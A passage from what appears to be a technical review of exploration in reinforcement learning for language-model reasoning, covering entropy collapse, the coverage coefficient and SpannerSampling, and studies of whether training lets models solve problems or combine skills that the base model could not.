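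| C | 39% | 10% | −0.097 | falls |

B works best, but A's score rises about 17 times as fast. Since the shares must add up to 100%, B's share falls. It would rise again once C had nearly vanished, because A would then be slightly below average. With exact updates and unlimited time, B would win. But a real run estimates these changes from a few answers at a time, and an approach that becomes rare enough stops appearing in those answers.

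### Entropy and reward

Researchers usually track this narrowing by measuring entropy. If the model always picks the same token, the entropy is 0. If it gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and for an even split between two tokens it is 0.69.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. In every run where they did nothing to prevent it, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. After 800 updates, both figures were above 90%, so the last two thirds of training added little.

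They found that a simple curve relates accuracy R to entropy H:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When the entropy reaches 0, exp(H) is 1, so the curve predicts a maximum accuracy of b − a. For example, if a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, accuracy would be 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at 0. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms followed the same curve.

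This relation suggests, but does not prove, an exploration ceiling that can be calculated in advance, because two quantities that both change fast and then level off will fit a smooth curve whether or not one causes the other. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which an adjustable bonus kept entropy near its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and ended higher than that of a model trained without the bonus. A model can therefore improve without using up its entropy. Cui and colleagues also say that the relation may not be universal, because work with other starting models, or with answers from outside the model, had found different patterns.

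They also explain why entropy falls. If a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and training raises the first to 95%, entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.20. If training instead raises the second token to 20%, entropy climbs to 0.50. In general, for a small update with learning rate η,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), π(a) × A(a))

where π(a) is the probability of an action, A(a) its advantage, and Cov the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Reinforcing likely actions lowers entropy, and reinforcing unlikely ones raises it. The derivation assumes a separate adjustable score for every action in every situation, which a neural network does not have. But when the researchers trained a 7B model, the measured covariance followed the fall in entropy closely. It stayed positive throughout, and it was higher for easy problems, where the answers the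 model favours are usually right.

Some of the fall in entropy comes from clipping, the limit PPO and GRPO place on how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses training with random rewards, from which a model can learn nothing about correctness. Under certain conditions, the limit on increases still lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it. Adjusting these limits can prevent entropy from collapsing.

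Keeping entropy up does not reliably help, however. When Cui and colleagues tried a standard entropy bonus, small weights had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and the one that stabilised entropy did no better than other methods. They had more success with KL-Cov, which limits changes only on the small fraction of tokens with the highest covariance. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7B model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32B model. Because these scores are for single attempts, they are evidence that early narrowing had reduced accuracy somewhat, but not that the models reached solutions outside the base model's coverage.

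*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several such methods on 3B and 7B models and finds that higher entropy does not consistently go with higher final accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71% on MATH500 with the 7B model. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that entropy can also rise because the model spreads its probability over invalid answers.

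One run in the 2026 comparison collapsed. It used Clip-Cov, a second method from Cui and colleagues, which leaves some high-covariance tokens out of the update. The 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its answers had started running to the length limit without giving a result, so nearly every group contained only wrong answers and most updates provided no signal for recovery.

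### Lost openings in Countdown

Researchers cannot tell from entropy which solutions disappear. For most mathematics problems, nobody can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li used Countdown, a number puzzle whose solutions can all be listed. The player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. An exact solver lists every solution and groups them by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. Both solutions above have the opening "4 ×".

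Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also examined saved checkpoints from a public GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They sampled 320 answers per test problem, using 150 problems for the first run and 135 problems for the second. Breadth in the next table is the share of all valid solutions that appeared in those samples.

| Run | Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
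| PPO | 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO | 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO | 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO | 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The PPO run first increased the model's breadth and then reduced it. At the start, fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had a valid format, so early training uncovered solutions that bad formatting had hidden. The 67% fall in breadth that Zhou and Li report took place between steps 50 and 275. The final model still had slightly more breadth and a higher pass@256 than the base model.

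After step 50, though, the model solved no new problems. The final model solved none of the problems that the step-50 model had missed, and it failed on 33 that the step-50 model had solved, even with 2,048 samples each. Breadth also fell from 56% to 29% on the 58 problems that both models solved, so the decline is not only due to forgetting how to do hard problems.

A model can stop producing a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. To separate these causes, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by the solver and measured how likely each token was at an early and a late checkpoint of each run. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, tokens up to the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely. The GRPO run showed the same contrast.

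The researchers then supplied the opening, with a line such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. At step 275, this raised the rate of valid solutions with the chosen opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. Supplying openings had a similar effect at step 50, raising the rate from 0.9% to 11.3%, so the increase alone does not show that training had closed them off. Better evidence comes from 28 openings that the model had used successfully at step 50 but that were missing from all 320 samples at step 275. The later model could still complete these calculations, though it hardly ever began them. Given one of these openings, it found a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier model.

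In Countdown, only 6 to 10 tokens remain after the opening, so most of the difficulty is in starting correctly, whereas longer mathematics answers leave more room for later mistakes. On six mathematics benchmarks, Zhou and Li used the first calculation in an answer as a stand-in for the opening. After RLVR, the entropy of this choice was 30% lower in a 7B model and 41% lower in a 14B model, while pass@64 hardly changed. On a school problem about how many cookies Henry baked last year, the 7B base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, 53 of which set up one identical equation.

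This loss is harmless because both models solve the problem. A similar loss of variety would matter more on problems the model has not solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer different final answers than the base model even on training questions they had never solved, so they had fewer chances to reach the right one.

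Other experiments confirm that variety falls, though this doesn't always harm the model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts the distinct correct solutions, beyond the first, among eight of a model's answers. After eight passes over the training data, this number had fallen by 98–99% for a 0.5B model and by 42–72% for larger ones, in some cases even though pass@8 had improved. In *BODHI* (2026), models trained with RLVR also produced less varied continuations of partial solutions. In mazes, however, their entropy fell even in corridors, where only one move makes sense, so part of the narrowing consists of dropping bad moves.

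The narrowing also depends on how the model was trained before RLVR. OLMo-3 7B had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. During RLVR its pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14. The Countdown runs are extreme in some respects. The PPO run sampled only one answer each time it came to a problem and had no penalty for moving away from the base model.

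### The coverage coefficient

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses mathematically whether a better method of exploration could avoid this dependence on the base model. It counts the answers the model samples separately from the answers whose reward the learner obtains, two quantities that rise together in ordinary training.

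The learner in their theory maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the trained policy and π_ref the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective, π*, multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any prompt x and answer y:

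C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, an answer can be at most exp(1/β), or about 22,000, times as likely under π* as under the base model, because of the penalty. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 answers, π* solves it 96% of the time and the coefficient is 957, close to the number of samples it takes to find a solution. If the base model succeeds once in a million answers, the limit means that π* solves the problem only 2% of the time, and the coefficient is about 21,600.

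Online DPO is a simple training method that samples two answers from the current model, compares their rewards and updates the model. An earlier result, which Foster and colleagues build on, shows that it can need at least as many rewards as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. The method explores only passively, since it finds good answers only when the current model happens to sample them.

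Active exploration, which chooses answers for the information their rewards would provide, can remove the coverage coefficient from the number of rewards needed if one answer's reward helps predict the rewards of others. The theory assumes linear softmax policies, in which d numbers, called features, describe each answer, and a policy raises or lowers the answer's probability according to a weighted sum of them. It also assumes that π* belongs to this class, so differences in reward follow the same weighted sum. If d is 10, a learner with noise-free rewards could work out the weights from about ten well-chosen comparisons and then predict the reward of an answer that nobody has checked. When rewards are noisy, XPO, an earlier method with an exploration bonus, needs a number of rewards that grows with d² and not with C_cov.

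Predicting which answers would be good does not produce one, however. In the theory the learner has no direct view of the possible answers. It can only request samples from a model, through what Foster and colleagues call a sampling oracle, and it sees an answer's features once the answer has been sampled. They prove that any algorithm in this setting must either check a constant fraction of all possible answers or, in the worst case, draw a number of samples on the order of

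min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C_cov }

The proof uses a problem with a single good answer hidden among many useless ones. The learner can either search through possible weights until some policy makes the hidden answer likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or sample from the base model about C_cov times until the answer appears. The bound holds even if the learner can sample from every policy in the class.

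The proof covers only one prompt, so it does not rule out that training on easier problems raises the chance of solving a harder one. Its assumptions also describe, at best, a language model in which only the last layer is trained. Actual training changes every layer, and so changes the features the last layer uses.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and keeps the number of samples polynomial in C_cov. Its first phase draws many pairs of answers from the base model and examines their features before querying any rewards. It discards a pair if the two answers differ in a way that earlier pairs already cover. Otherwise, it queries both rewards and adds the pair to a small collection, the spanner. A thousand sampled proofs that differ in only a few respects would require only a handful of checks.

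The second phase repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the weights from all the rewards collected so far.
2. Draw answers from the base model and accept each with a probability that increases with its estimated reward. Where the spanner gives too little information, the algorithm ignores the estimate.
3. Ask for the reward of the accepted answer and of one ordinary base-model answer, and add both to the data.

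The number of rewards grows with d² and does not depend on coverage. The number of samples is proportional to C_cov times the square of the number of rewards. The final policy also filters samples from the base model, so each answer after training takes up to about C_cov of them, or roughly a thousand for the one-in-a-thousand problem.

Foster and colleagues show that changing the training objective, for example by adding an exploration bonus to the loss, can't in general produce a model that finds informative answers efficiently. Whatever the loss, training produces some policy in the linear softmax class, and the algorithm explores by sampling from that policy. They construct a case in which every such policy puts nearly all its probability on one useless answer, unless its weights encode a solution to a hard logic puzzle (choosing true or false for many variables to satisfy as many clauses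 as possible). Finding an exploratory policy is then as hard as solving the puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids the puzzle because it selects among samples from the base model and doesn't need a policy in the class that would generate the selected answers.

This result assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, an unproved but widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. The result concerns the worst case, so an exploration bonus may still work on ordinary mathematics problems.

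Needing fewer reward evaluations helps when feedback is slow or expensive, for instance when experts grade each answer. It helps little in the basic form of RLVR, where checking a final answer against a known one takes almost no compute but generating the answer takes thousands of tokens. The amount of generation needed still depends on the coverage coefficient.

### Resets and single steps

The coefficient is so large partly because it refers to whole answers. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 1/10 if the previous steps were right. A complete answer is then correct once in 10^10 attempts on average. If the learner can recognise a right step as soon as it appears, save the text up to that point, and start its next attempts from there, each step takes ten tries on average and the whole solution takes about 100 step attempts.

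Foster and colleagues define a second coefficient for this situation, C_cond, which is the largest ratio between the probabilities that π* and the base model assign to a single step, given the text before it. In the example, C_cond is at most 10, while C_cov can be close to 10^10 if β is small enough. They prove that the algorithm MultiTurnSpannerSampling can learn with a number of samples that is polynomial in C_cond, d and the number of steps, and does not depend on C_cov.

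The algorithm has to be able to reset, which means running the base model from any chosen text. A language model allows this, but resets alone would not be enough. After one right step out of ten, the base model completes the solution once in 10^9 attempts. A few hundred continuations would almost certainly all fail whether the first step was right or wrong, so they could not be used to judge that step. The theorem does not provide a checker for single steps either, because only complete answers are rewarded.

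Instead of a checker, the theorem assumes that π* is a step-by-step policy whose preferences at each step are linear in known features. The value of a partial answer then also follows a linear rule, apart from a term that is the same for every next step. The algorithm can estimate this rule from a limited set of informative partial answers. It works from the last step back to the first, much as the backward algorithm does in Montezuma's Revenge. Once it has learned the later steps, it can finish an early partial answer well enough for the final reward to indicate whether the beginning was promising.

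This is a strong assumption, because the best policy need not have this step-by-step form even if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Foster and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof of concept, since the number of samples needed grows much faster with the other quantities than it does for SpannerSampling.

The supplied openings in Countdown are a simple case of a reset, in which the solver identifies the right first step. Steps can also be longer than a token or a calculation, such as a lemma in a proof. A proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true, which is more feedback than an ordinary written solution provides, but the learner still has to judge whether the lemma helps prove the theorem.

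## Cases where training solved problems the base model could not

Failed attempts at programming problems can still provide some feedback, because a program that fails may pass some of its tests. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) rewarded these partial successes to train a model on a type of puzzle it had failed in all 128 attempts. The trained model solved every test puzzle. This is some of the strongest evidence against a fixed exploration ceiling, but the result depended on several conditions.

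### From 0% to 100% on a new puzzle language

Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a benchmark of programming problems generated from templates. Its main test of new abilities uses Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. One type of machine removes the square at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that square's colour, and another adds a square at the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so that neither could have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

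The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Sun and colleagues first trained it with GRPO on 742 puzzles, giving a reward of 1 to a factory that passed every test and 0 to any other. The model made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce.

Sun and colleagues then set the reward to the share of tests passed, so a factory that passed seven tests out of ten earned 0.7. The average reward rose but levelled off after about 100 steps, and almost no factory passed every test. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. They call this jump "grokking", a term for the sudden improvement that some networks show long after they have memorised their training data.

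The flat stretch probably contained some successes. Each step used 16 answers to each of 48 prompts, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 answers. The paper gives the success rate after the partial-credit stage as below 0.01% in one place and below 1% in others. A rate of 0.01% would mean about 35 successes over the stretch, and 1% would mean about 3,500. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors, so stopping after one flat day would have missed the jump.

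Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, on the HAS puzzles. They also found that adding up to three earlier successes to a prompt's group made the jump come sooner but slowed the rise that followed. Showing the model which tests its factory had failed, and letting it continue, also helped but made training less stable.

### How much the partial credit explains

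One objection is that partial credit guided the model to the solution, as points for each ladder on the way to the key would guide an agent in Montezuma's Revenge. If so, the experiment shows the value of a graded reward more than that of exploration.

The failure of the all-or-nothing reward supports this objection. But training with partial credit alone stalled with almost no complete solutions, and the model learned to solve the puzzles only after the researchers removed the partial credit. Replacing the partial-credit stage with easier puzzles also worked. The researchers trained the model on three basic families, then on REGEX, a family about recognising patterns on the tape, and finally on HAS, where it reached near-complete success. When they replaced REGEX with a family of similar difficulty about comparing numbers, the success rate on HAS stayed low, so the model had to learn something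 from the intermediate puzzles that HAS required.

Partial credit was not always enough either. On PREPEND, a harder family of problems, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

The successful run used ordinary sampling throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploration methods. It does show that a model can learn to solve problems on which it initially scored zero at pass@128. The 100% score reflects a narrow ability, however, because all HAS puzzles have the same form and one general procedure can solve them all. This may also be why success came so suddenly.

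### Transfer to harder and combined tasks

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different set of problems, in which the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside moving containers. The base model could already solve some of the basic problems, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. They trained the model on basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. They then tested the model on other kinds of problems.

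| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | near 0% |

The result on the combined problems is the most impressive, because the base model had scored near zero on them. In the last row, the starting conditions make the ball repeat the same path forever, and the model would have needed a new idea to handle that case.

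Training was less successful in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Sun and several of the same co-authors, trained models on separate mathematical skills and then tested them on problems that needed two of those skills together. The models often scored above 69% on the individual skills but almost always failed to combine them. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can merge two pieces of simulation code, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning.

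### ProRL and long training on many tasks

In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA published ProRL, the best-known paper to claim that reinforcement learning can expand what an existing language model can solve. They trained a 1.5B-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They chose varied problems to keep the model from specialising too narrowly.

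ProRL's training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty protects variety, but over a long training run it grows as the model improves and can eventually cancel the benefit of further learning. ProRL occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, so the model can keep changing by a limited amount between replacements. These reference resets are unrelated to the resets in Go-Explore.

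Liu, Diao and colleagues found the largest gains where the base model was weakest. On some logic puzzles, the base model failed however many samples they drew, while the trained model succeeded reliably. On some mathematics benchmarks, where the base model already did well, they found little or no expansion in what the model could solve. Sun and colleagues likewise say the evidence for expansion comes from letter-based puzzles in Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated tasks.

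The dispute is also sharpest over the puzzles, since some of the gains there may come from learning the required format. ProRL may have taught the model to solve certain puzzles, but the model lost more answers than it gained in Wu and colleagues' retest, which does not support a general expansion in the problems it can solve. The training mix also has so many kinds of problem that it's hard to tell which part of the method produced a given gain. This is one reason other researchers turned to artificial tasks.

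### Combining functions the model already knew

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit".

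In the first stage, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of a single function and had it work out the output. They then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, so it had to remember what each function name stood for. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final string. They trained the model on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of others.

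Training on single functions hardly helped the model combine them. The model reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had not been trained on chains of those lengths.

On chains of five functions, the advantage also grew with more attempts. A model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. Yuan and colleagues conclude that those tests mostly used problems on which the base model had little left to learn.

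Before the second stage, more than half the answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether. After training on pairs, none did, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li used. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% without any reinforcement learning on Countdown, but the model had to learn the puzzle's basic arithmetic first. A model without that preparation failed completely.

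Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models directly on Countdown. The models handled problems with more numbers than those in training and expressions with unfamiliar shapes, but stayed weak on expressions that nest towards the right, such as 9 − (2 × (3 + 1)).

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to existing problems by making the answer to one an input to the next. Training on such pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4B model and from 58% to 78% for a 30B model. These are average accuracies, so they do not show whether coverage grew. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough to teach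 a model to combine them.

### Why failed attempts matter

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct answers. After training on the same pairs of functions, the model scored 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% after reinforcement learning. Both methods learn from the model's own successes, so sampling successes can't fully explain the gain from reinforcement learning.

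Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, explain the difference by what GRPO learns from failures. Suppose that n of the G answers in a group are correct, and that a certain step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. GRPO then changes the probability of that step roughly in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

For example, 4 of 16 answers might be correct, with an invalid shortcut in 2 of those 4 and in 9 of the 12 wrong ones. The shortcut's rate among correct answers minus its rate among wrong ones is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the four correct answers, so the model learns the shortcut from the two that contain it.

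They observed this effect in a small model that they had pretrained from scratch on an artificial language. The rules of the language replace a letter with a string, for instance "a" with "bc" and "c" with "ae". The model learned to apply such rules in both directions, one at a time. In the reinforcement-learning task, it had to shrink a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule per step would exceed that limit, so the model needed shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

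The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

This evidence is unusually clean because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Llama had already been trained on a great deal of text and code, so further training may have brought out an existing tendency to combine functions. However, the 256-token limit was part of the reason the base model failed. With more tokens, it might have solved some of the problems one rule at a time, so the training may have taught it a shorter method for problems it could already solve.

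Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first fine-tuned the model to remove one component at a time. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four levels of increasing difficulty. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a simplification that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

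### What the model had to know beforehand

Two studies from 2026 found that reinforcement learning did not teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In one of them, *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with renamed numbers, then used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five problems. The model learned to solve these chains if the fine-tuning examples included chains of two. After fine-tuning on single problems alone, it had the individual skills but made no progress on the chains.

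Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning on pairs, which their model could probably sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started on chains of three or more, which their model may never have solved.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found a stricter limit in programs that transform coloured grids. When the model had been fine-tuned on single operations, GRPO produced no correct two-step programs. With 250 two-step examples in the fine-tuning data, the model solved 33.6% of the two-step problems within 64 attempts. GRPO then added about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and performance on longer programs stayed flat.

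The examples also had to require two steps. Flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically gives the same result as the single operation "rotate by 180 degrees", so a model can learn such an example without combining operations. Examples with such shortcuts were almost useless.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the methods the model had learned before reinforcement learning. In some problems the model carried out a list of operations, which suits working forwards. In others it had to find an unknown starting number, which suits working backwards. They fine-tuned separate models on one or both methods and then trained each on longer problems. The table gives accuracy on these problems before and after reinforcement learning.

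| Method in the fine-tuning examples | Calculation | Finding the unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the backwards method and taught the mixed model when to use each method. It did not lead a model with only one method to discover the other.

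Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

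Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of the lengths seen in pretraining. On longer problems, pass@128 consistently rose when the model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains reached 42 percentage points and extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not have this effect. They call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence".

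They propose that this resolves the dispute, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests had already seen many similar problems. This explanation fits only partly, because Yue and colleagues' base model still failed many of its Omni-MATH training problems after 256 attempts, yet coverage of the training problems fell during training. Perhaps too few of those problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

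In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much pretraining data a model needed about a setting before reinforcement learning could carry skills over to it. They used word problems with the same structure but different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning failed when the new setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is still about 100 million tokens.

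Extra pretraining on problems at the edge of the model's competence, which Zhang and colleagues call mid-training, also prepared the model for reinforcement learning. With total compute fixed, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points on the hardest problems. A larger share of reinforcement learning helped on these problems, while a larger share of mid-training helped on problems that required 11 to 14 operations.

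### Strategy-Guided Exploration

These studies mostly change the training data or the reward. Strategy-Guided Exploration, a method from Apple, instead changes how the model samples its attempts. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues designed it for agents that act in several steps (*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, 2026). Before each action, the model writes a short strategy in plain language. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, so that strategies vary between attempts but the model still carries them out carefully.

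In one phone task, the agent has to save a note as a .txt file, which requires opening a menu. Ordinary sampling produced many taps at slightly different points on the same label. With varied strategies, the taps covered several parts of the screen, including the menu.

The method also reuses strategies from earlier attempts. After a failure, the model may receive the failed strategy in a later attempt at the same task, with an instruction to criticise it and try something else. After a success, the model may receive the strategy that worked and look for another one inspired by it.

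On 606 hard programming problems, the base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts no longer helped. A model trained with Strategy-Guided Exploration had an average success rate of 73%, compared with 64% for the best competing method. It must therefore have solved at least 24 more problems than the base model. It also exceeded the base model's limit on simulated household tasks, but on phone and app tasks it did so only when given several attempts.

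Those comparisons use the training tasks. The next table gives success rates with one attempt on new tasks.

| Tasks | Base model | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone control | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Apps and tools | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

This method provides the most direct evidence in this section that better exploration can help. But the base model's 2,048 attempts were independent, while attempts during training could build on earlier failures, including error messages. A base model with the same information might have solved some of the extra problems. The method also needs a capable starting model. On programming problems that a 4B model had failed in 256 attempts, it improved the training of 4B and 8B models, but a 0.6B model's scores stayed close to zero.

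### Three senses of "new"

A solution can be new in the sense that the base model did not produce it in k samples. DELTA and Strategy-Guided Exploration both provide good evidence of gains in this sense. Whether a solution counts as new depends on k, however. If all 100 HAS test puzzles were equally hard, 128 failures on each would show only that the base model's chance of success per sample was below about 0.023%.

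A solution can also be a new combination of known skills. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 3,125 attempts. If training raises each step to 80%, the model solves the problem 33% of the time. It has only become more reliable at steps it could already perform, but the solution could easily look new in a test that gives the base model 1,024 samples. Sharpening individual steps can therefore expand the set of problems that a model solves in practice. The composition studies support this for models that sometimes succeed at the easier combinations.

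In the strictest sense, a new skill is one the base model lacked. Pass@k can't show that a skill was absent, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. Researchers need to control what the model learned beforehand, and in experiments that did so, reinforcement learning did not produce the missing skill. Zhang and colleagues' models failed in unseen settings, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models did not discover the other method of calculation. Game agents acquire skills from random play, but Yuan and colleagues expect random exploration to be an inefficient way for a language model to learn complex basic skills.

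## Novelty bonuses for language models

A language model that has never solved a problem could earn a novelty bonus for trying a different approach, much as game agents earned one for reaching new rooms. But this requires a way to detect whether an approach is different. Two answers can make the same argument in entirely different words, or share a page of algebra and differ only at the step that matters. Counting how often each exact text has appeared would be useless, because almost every answer would be new, just as almost every Atari screen was.

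Since 2025, several groups have proposed measures of novelty that go beyond differences in wording. These measures must also be designed to avoid rewarding gibberish, since a model can always produce text that nobody has seen before.

### Coin-flip counts and prediction errors

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, applied the coin-flip network from games to text. In their method, MERCI, a second copy of the language model reads each answer and, at every token, produces a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, that represents the text so far. A small network is trained to predict 20 random coin flips from the hidden state. As in the games, the average square of its outputs estimates 1/N, where N is how many times similar states have come up. Zhang and colleagues first train the network on answers from the starting model, so it already recognises common text when reinforcement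 learning begins.

The method combines the uncertainty at each token into one bonus for the whole answer. In most games, an agent may be unsure both where an action leads and what reward it will bring. When a language model adds a token, the next state is the longer text, so only the reward is uncertain. The variance of an answer's estimated value is then at most the sum of the variances at its tokens, and the bonus should be the square root of that sum. Taking the square root at each token and adding up the results would exaggerate the novelty of long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a variance of 1, the square root of the sum is 10, but the sum of the square roots is 100.

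The bonus for an answer of l tokens is

B = √( (1/l) × Σ ‖f(s_i)‖² / d )

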